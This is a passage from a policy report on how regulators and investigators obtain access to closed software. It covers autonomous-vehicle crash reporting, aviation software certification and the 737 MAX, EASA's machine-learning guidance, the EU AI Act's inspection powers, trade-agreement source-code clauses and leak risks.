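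Recalls have also exposed problems that did not show up in the averages. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had recorded at least 19 cases with cameras on its own buses, some after Waymo said it had updated the software. No child was hurt, so these violations did not appear in the injury rate either. By November 30, 2026, Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

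### The duty to report crashes

The public can count Waymo's crashes because NHTSA issued a standing order in June 2021. It required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system such as Autopilot, had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. The order did not cover a car that entered a construction site without hitting anything.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the order. Companies got five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and companies running driverless cars did not have to report minor crashes with damage of $1,000 or less. Removing trivial reports saves work for companies and regulators, but a drop in reports from earlier years may not mean there were fewer crashes.

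Companies could ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating under the conditions its maker designed it for, and the written description of the crash. In 2025 Tesla claimed confidentiality for all three, while Waymo let the public read its descriptions. NHTSA still received the full reports. Outsiders could count Tesla's reported crashes but could not tell whether a new software version had stopped a particular kind of crash. The reports contained no mileage, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from them alone.

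A detailed description of how a company's software works may contain legitimate secrets, but a sentence saying that the car hit a parked van at dusk would probably not help a competitor. NHTSA could protect real secrets by requiring a short public description of each crash alongside a confidential one.

### What a military version would need

| | Uber | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the main records | Uber | Tesla, with a copy in the wrecked car | Waymo |
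| Who could demand them | NTSB | The victims, through a judge | NHTSA and the California DMV |
| What the public got | A detailed report after 20 months | Trial evidence after six years | Crash reports, averages and a late notice of the freeway ban |

Independence made the biggest difference in Tempe, where the NTSB could criticize the company, the state and the federal regulator in the same report. Such criticism would be much harder for a military investigator who belongs to the command that ordered a strike. The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent, but the secretary of defense can stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, provided Congress is told. A board investigating strikes would need independence similar to the NTSB's, staff with security clearances, and the right to publish at least its main findings.

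The US armed forces already use part of the civilian model after serious aircraft accidents. Investigators in one inquiry look only for causes and can promise witnesses confidentiality, while a separate inquiry produces a report that families can read. Separate inquiries could also work for strikes, but only up to a point, because the facts that explain why a missile hit a school may also prove a war crime. A government cannot promise to ignore such evidence, so officers would have more reason to stay silent than Uber's engineers had.

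People harmed in a war have almost no chance of getting data through a lawsuit, as the Tesla victims did. US law generally bars claims against the government that arise from combat or in a foreign country, and the government can ask a judge to keep state secrets out of a trial. The families of the children killed in Minab are therefore unlikely to get a court to order a search of the military's servers.

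Averages would also be hard to publish for weapons. Waymo can compare its crashes with police records, but after an airstrike there may be no reliable count of the dead, and the attacking army often cannot visit the site. Even a low average rate of civilian deaths could hide a repeated failure to recognize schools, just as Waymo's average hid its trouble with construction closures.

Keeping the logs safe would be easier. The truth about Tesla's snapshot came out because a second copy existed outside the company's control. When a targeting platform runs on a classified network, its supplier may have no copy of the logs, and the command under investigation may control the only one. The military could automatically send a sealed copy of each strike's records to an inspector outside that command, who would open it if someone credibly reported civilian deaths. This would require secure storage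 and strict limits on access, but it would not reveal anything to an enemy or require a supplier to share its code.

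## Regulators' access to closed software: aircraft certification and the EU AI Act

Aviation authorities can examine a manufacturer's software before an aircraft carries passengers, whereas crash investigators usually see it only after someone has been hurt. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The software stays closed to everyone else, so the public depends on officials to inspect the right parts of it.

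### How regulators certify flight software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines may fly it. Both accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American aviation body RTCA, as a way for developers to show that the aircraft's software is fit to fly. The standard sorts software by the harm a failure could cause. Developers must meet 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft, and 26 for Level D software, whose failure could cause only minor trouble.

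Many of the objectives concern the links between requirements, code and tests. The developer breaks each aircraft requirement down into detailed software requirements, writes code to meet them and tests the code against them. A reviewer must be able to trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any piece of code to the reason it exists. The developer has to remove or justify any code that isn't tied to a requirement. Under such a system, the New York DNA laboratory's unreported rule for dropping data would have needed a written requirement and its own tests.

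Regulators read only part of this. Developers routinely submit three documents: a plan, a list identifying the exact version of the software, and a summary of the work. They keep everything else, including the source code, available for inspection, so regulators can look at any of it without storing a copy. The regulators' engineers usually trace a sample of requirements through to the code and the test results.

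Testing the finished product could not replace this work. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

### A coverage requirement

DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Suppose a program should sound an alarm if the aircraft is in the air and either of two sensors detects smoke. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, a rule that engineers call modified condition/decision coverage. Four tests are enough here:

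| Test | In the air | Sensor 1 detects smoke | Sensor 2 detects smoke | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is flying, tests 1 and 3 only in the first sensor, and tests 3 and 4 only in the second sensor.

Suppose a programmer typed "and" instead of "or", so that the alarm needs smoke at both sensors. A Level B tester could try smoke at both sensors, first in the air and then on the ground. The alarm would correctly sound in the air and stay silent on the ground, so the tester would miss the mistake. Test 1 in the table would reveal it. The method also saves work, because a decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations but may need only 11 tests.

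### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor gave false readings, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

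The code met its requirements, so a reviewer comparing the two would have found no discrepancy. The mistake was in the requirements and in Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. DO-178C is a good way to show that a program matches its specification, but other reviews must establish that the specification is safe.

The FAA had the legal right to inspect whatever it needed for those reviews, but it delegated much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees, as American law allows. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Separate groups had each received only fragments of information about the software. The panel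 also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

Boeing's disclosures were also incomplete. It first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not.

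A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. The pilot judged the result catastrophic, and Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the government's request.

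More source code would probably have helped the FAA less than a complete record of changes and the simulator results. An engineer could have found the 2.5-degree limit in the code, but only by knowing to look for it. In December 2020, Congress responded with a law that makes manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. The law also stops the FAA from delegating work on novel safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about pilots. The FAA still delegates work and probably could not manage otherwise, since Boeing's engineers know far more about Boeing's aircraft than any official could.

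### Why trained networks fit these rules badly

The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, repeated for every input, with very few decisions. A test with one photograph can run nearly all of it. A developer could report almost complete code coverage after that one test and have learned almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which depends on its weights.

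Nobody can trace a weight back to a requirement either. A company that wants a camera system to recognize runways can write that requirement down, but it cannot break the requirement into the detailed rules that DO-178C expects. If it could, it wouldn't need a neural network. The training pictures and their labels take the place of those rules.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* describes an alternative called learning assurance. The developer of the runway camera would first define the conditions in which the system has to work, such as the range of heights, light and weather. It would then show that its pictures cover those conditions and are correctly labelled. After training, it would measure the model's errors on pictures not used in training, and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one it trained. Reviewers would assess how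 well the data cover the operating conditions, rather than how well the tests cover the code, as they do under DO-178C.

This method is probably the best substitute available, but it gives less certainty because reviewers cannot count the ways a runway can look as they can count the decisions in a program. Under it, the developer of the US Air Force's missile detector would at least have had to state that all the detector's training data came from a slanted view.

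European regulators are still turning the method into rules. In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on a first proposal, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers models that learn from fixed sets of data and leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for later. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA presented the first proposal to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, alongside a proposed third version of its guidance (EASA, 2026). A company that wants to certify a runway camera can read in some detail what EASA is likely to ask, but the rules are not final.

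### Who sees what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to AI that companies sell or use in the European Union. It puts most duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. These are either systems for listed uses, such as biometric identification, hiring, policing and the courts, or AI that performs a safety function in a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices.

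Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to aircraft and cars, so regulators cannot use it to demand the source code of an airliner or a driverless taxi. Lawmakers are supposed to build the Act's requirements into transport law over time. In July 2026, an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added machinery to the products treated this way. It also requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in more of its aviation rules.

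The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling the system, and must keep the documentation for ten years. It must describe the design, where the training data came from, how people labelled and cleaned the data, how the provider tested the system, and what changed over the system's life. This is close to the material that would have helped most with the sepsis alarm and the Air Force's detector. Smaller companies may use a simplified form of the documentation.

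| Who | What they may see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A short entry in an EU database for most listed high-risk uses; a summary of the training content of general-purpose models | Always |
| An organization using a high-risk system | Instructions, including the system's accuracy and known risks | With the product |
| An outside assessor | Documentation and data sets; the trained model and its parameters | The model only after all other reasonable means have failed |
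| A national authority | Documentation and data sets; source code | The code only if two conditions are met |
| The Commission's AI Office | A general-purpose model's code, weights and hosting infrastructure | If other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |

For most of the listed uses, nobody outside the company checks the system before it goes on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of software for hiring, policing or the courts assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems may do the same if they have fully followed official European standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. If the police or immigration services will use the biometric system, the public authority that supervises them acts as the assessor. Medical devices follow the procedure in medical device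 law, which often involves a notified body.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the steps a notified body can take to inspect a system. The body first reads the documentation, then gets full access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it runs its own. As a last resort, it can get the trained model, including its parameters. An assessor who followed these steps with Epic's first sepsis model would probably have noticed at the second step that the labels came from billing codes.

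The listed uses can cause harm, which weakens the argument for self-assessment that few assessors yet understand AI and that waiting for them would delay thousands of harmless products. A company that assesses its own policing software answers to nobody until an authority decides to inspect it, whereas the Boeing employees who checked the design at least answered to the FAA. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law, and policing would be a sensible place to start.

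### The two conditions for source code

National authorities called market surveillance authorities check products that are already on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, they get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and data sets where they need it. They may see the source code only after making a reasoned request, and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The authority needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
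- Tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

This order suits trained models, since data and tests usually reveal more than code does. But Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, point out that the Act gives no examples of when access is necessary. A provider could delay access by arguing that the authority has one more test to try. The conditions also work poorly against deliberate deception. Volkswagen's cars passed their laboratory tests, so an official who saw only those results and the company's documents would have had no reason to ask for the engine software.

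In such a case, it may be more useful for authorities to buy the product under a false identity and take it apart to look for violations, which Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou explain they have the power to do. The company cannot prepare a special version for the inspector because it doesn't know who the buyer is.

Article 74 mentions source code but not weights, which matter more for most modern AI. The rules for notified bodies do mention a model's parameters, and the Commission's rules for general-purpose models list code and weights separately. A provider could therefore argue that a national authority's right to the code does not include the weights. The authority could reasonably respond that the EU's general law on product checks lets it demand technical data and access to embedded software, but a court might have to decide.

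Critics of the draft law warned that providers might have deleted their training data before an authority asked for it, and that keeping it could conflict with privacy law, which limits companies to holding the personal data they need. Careful documentation of the data would then be the next best evidence.

Officials must keep what they learn confidential, and *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists source code among the secrets they must protect. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite the objection that this leaves civil society with little information that providers have not already filtered. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies may also claim basic facts about how a system works as trade secrets.

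*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) proposes that an authority should decide trade secrecy claims. The company would have to prove that it needs secrecy, and the authority would give written reasons that a court could review. The idea comes from a case in the EU's highest court, in which a company had refused to explain an automated credit check fully. The court ruled that a firm claiming a trade secret must let a court or authority weigh the claim. The paper applies the idea to public summaries of training data. The same process would suit disputes about high-risk systems just as well, though the officials who review the claims would need funding.

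### Powers over general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of tasks. The Commission enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

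The office may evaluate a model if the provider's answers are not enough to judge whether it follows the rules, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can have access to source code for these evaluations. Unlike national authorities, it does not have to exhaust other tests first.

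The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can ask for: the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. On paper, this is far more than independent testers of leading models have obtained by negotiation.

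The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to tune its model to the tests. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with a model provider over at least the previous 12 months. That is a reasonable precaution, but many of the people who know how to examine a large model work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them. The FAA's experience suggests that an authority without enough experts of its own may rely on the company's.

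The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers over some finished products, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order access and explanations, enter business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties. These powers do not cover medical devices and other regulated products, or most systems for the police and the courts, which national authorities still oversee.

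### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. European standards were late, and many governments had not set up their authorities in time.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
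| August 2, 2027 | Full enforcement for models that were on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and policing |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the third date. The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and a year for products. National authorities may demand source code only to check requirements that do not apply yet, so they have little use for this access until December 2027.

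Systems already on the market, except those intended for public authorities, will be exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A company that sells even one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. In 2029, a hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alarm that no one has assessed under the Act. The exemption is probably less valuable for AI than for most products, because a developer must forgo major improvements to keep it.

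### Military and national security uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the supplier is a private company. A drone that hunts tanks is exempt, as is a platform like Maven when only an army uses it. Lawmakers excluded defence because EU governments have kept responsibility for their own national security and because international law already governs weapons. But the legal duty to review a new weapon gives outside regulators no right to see its software.

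The word "exclusively" matters when one product has several kinds of buyer. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to border police has to meet the Act's requirements because of the border police, though the army's use stays exempt. The Act does not cover an army's use of a civilian product for targeting. If a police force later takes over software developed for the army, the software comes under the Act, and the force has to make sure that it complies.

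An army can benefit from this overlap, because the supplier of a product with a civilian version must already have documented its training data and tests. A military buyer can ask for a copy of that documentation in the contract at little extra cost. The AI Office may use what it learns under its new powers over finished products only for the purposes of the Act. A defence ministry considering the same product therefore cannot count on the regulator to share its findings and would have to gather the information itself.

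The exclusion refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models. The Commission can presumably evaluate the commercial version of a model that an army also uses, but its power over a version made only for the military is much less clear.

Secrecy need not rule out inspection. When a police or immigration service develops certain high-risk systems itself, the Act lets it keep the technical documentation on its own premises, but security-cleared staff from the supervising authority can see it immediately on request. EU governments could copy this arrangement for military software in their own laws.

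### Trade agreements that protect source code

Many trade agreements forbid governments from demanding the source code of foreign software as a condition for its import, sale or use. Technology companies wanted these clauses because some governments had demanded source code. In late 2014, for example, China adopted rules requiring companies that sold computer equipment to its banks to hand over source code, but it suspended the rules the next year after foreign protests.

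The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, has one of the strictest clauses, which protects algorithms as well as source code. However, a regulator or court may still require a company to make its code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure. The clause in the Trans-Pacific agreement, in force since 2018, is narrower. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The EU has also accepted source-code clauses in agreements with Japan, Britain and others.

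An FAA review of one aircraft, or a reasoned request under the AI Act for the code of one product, fits easily within the American exception. A law requiring every developer to deposit its code before selling anything probably would not. Kristina Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (2021) that trade clauses protecting source code could restrict the EU's ability to oversee AI. Her concern is most convincing for routine checks before sale and for checks by private assessors, who may not count as regulators. It is uncertain whether a clause written for source code protects a model's weights.

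These trade clauses do little to stop a military buyer from getting access to source code. The North American agreement's digital chapter does not apply to government procurement, and trade agreements generally let states protect their essential security interests. If an army lacks access to the code of its targeting software, the reason is almost always its contract with the supplier.

Governments have disagreed about whether to keep signing such clauses. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for one in World Trade Organization talks, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies, and the text negotiators settled on in 2024 left the clause out. But the EU included a source-code clause in the digital trade agreement it signed with Singapore in May 2025. The agreement the United States signed with Malaysia that October also bars Malaysia from requiring American companies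 to hand over source code as a condition of doing business.

### Leaks and the need to verify

According to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, Microsoft and Google were among the companies that worried about trade secrets when the EU was writing the AI Act. In December 2020, hackers stole documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine from the EU's drug regulator, the European Medicines Agency, and some later appeared online. The theft of a leading model's weights could do more damage, because the thieves could run the model at once and remove its safeguards.

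Regulators cannot rely on what companies choose to tell them. The FAA had an outdated description of Boeing's MCAS software, and Volkswagen's laboratory results did not show what its cars emitted on the road. Both companies had commercial reasons to keep the regulator uninformed, and they could do so without hiding the whole program.

Officials can reduce the risk of leaks by inspecting software where it is kept, as aviation regulators usually do. The AI Act also lets the Commission work on the provider's own computers. If the Commission uses its power to switch off logging, the provider can't see from the logs how evaluators are testing its model, but it also can't see whether one of them has copied it. The Commission could keep its own record of the evaluators' work where the provider can't access it, and have someone else check that record.

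Inspectors also have to know that the software they examine is the software in use. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined the source code of its telecommunications equipment, overseen by a board led by British officials. In 2018 the board could give only limited assurance about the equipment, partly because the inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. An AI regulator could check this more easily by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights it has examined, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number, and later comparing it with the fingerprint of the model in use. To do so, the regulator would need access to the computers that run the model, which in a war belong to the army.
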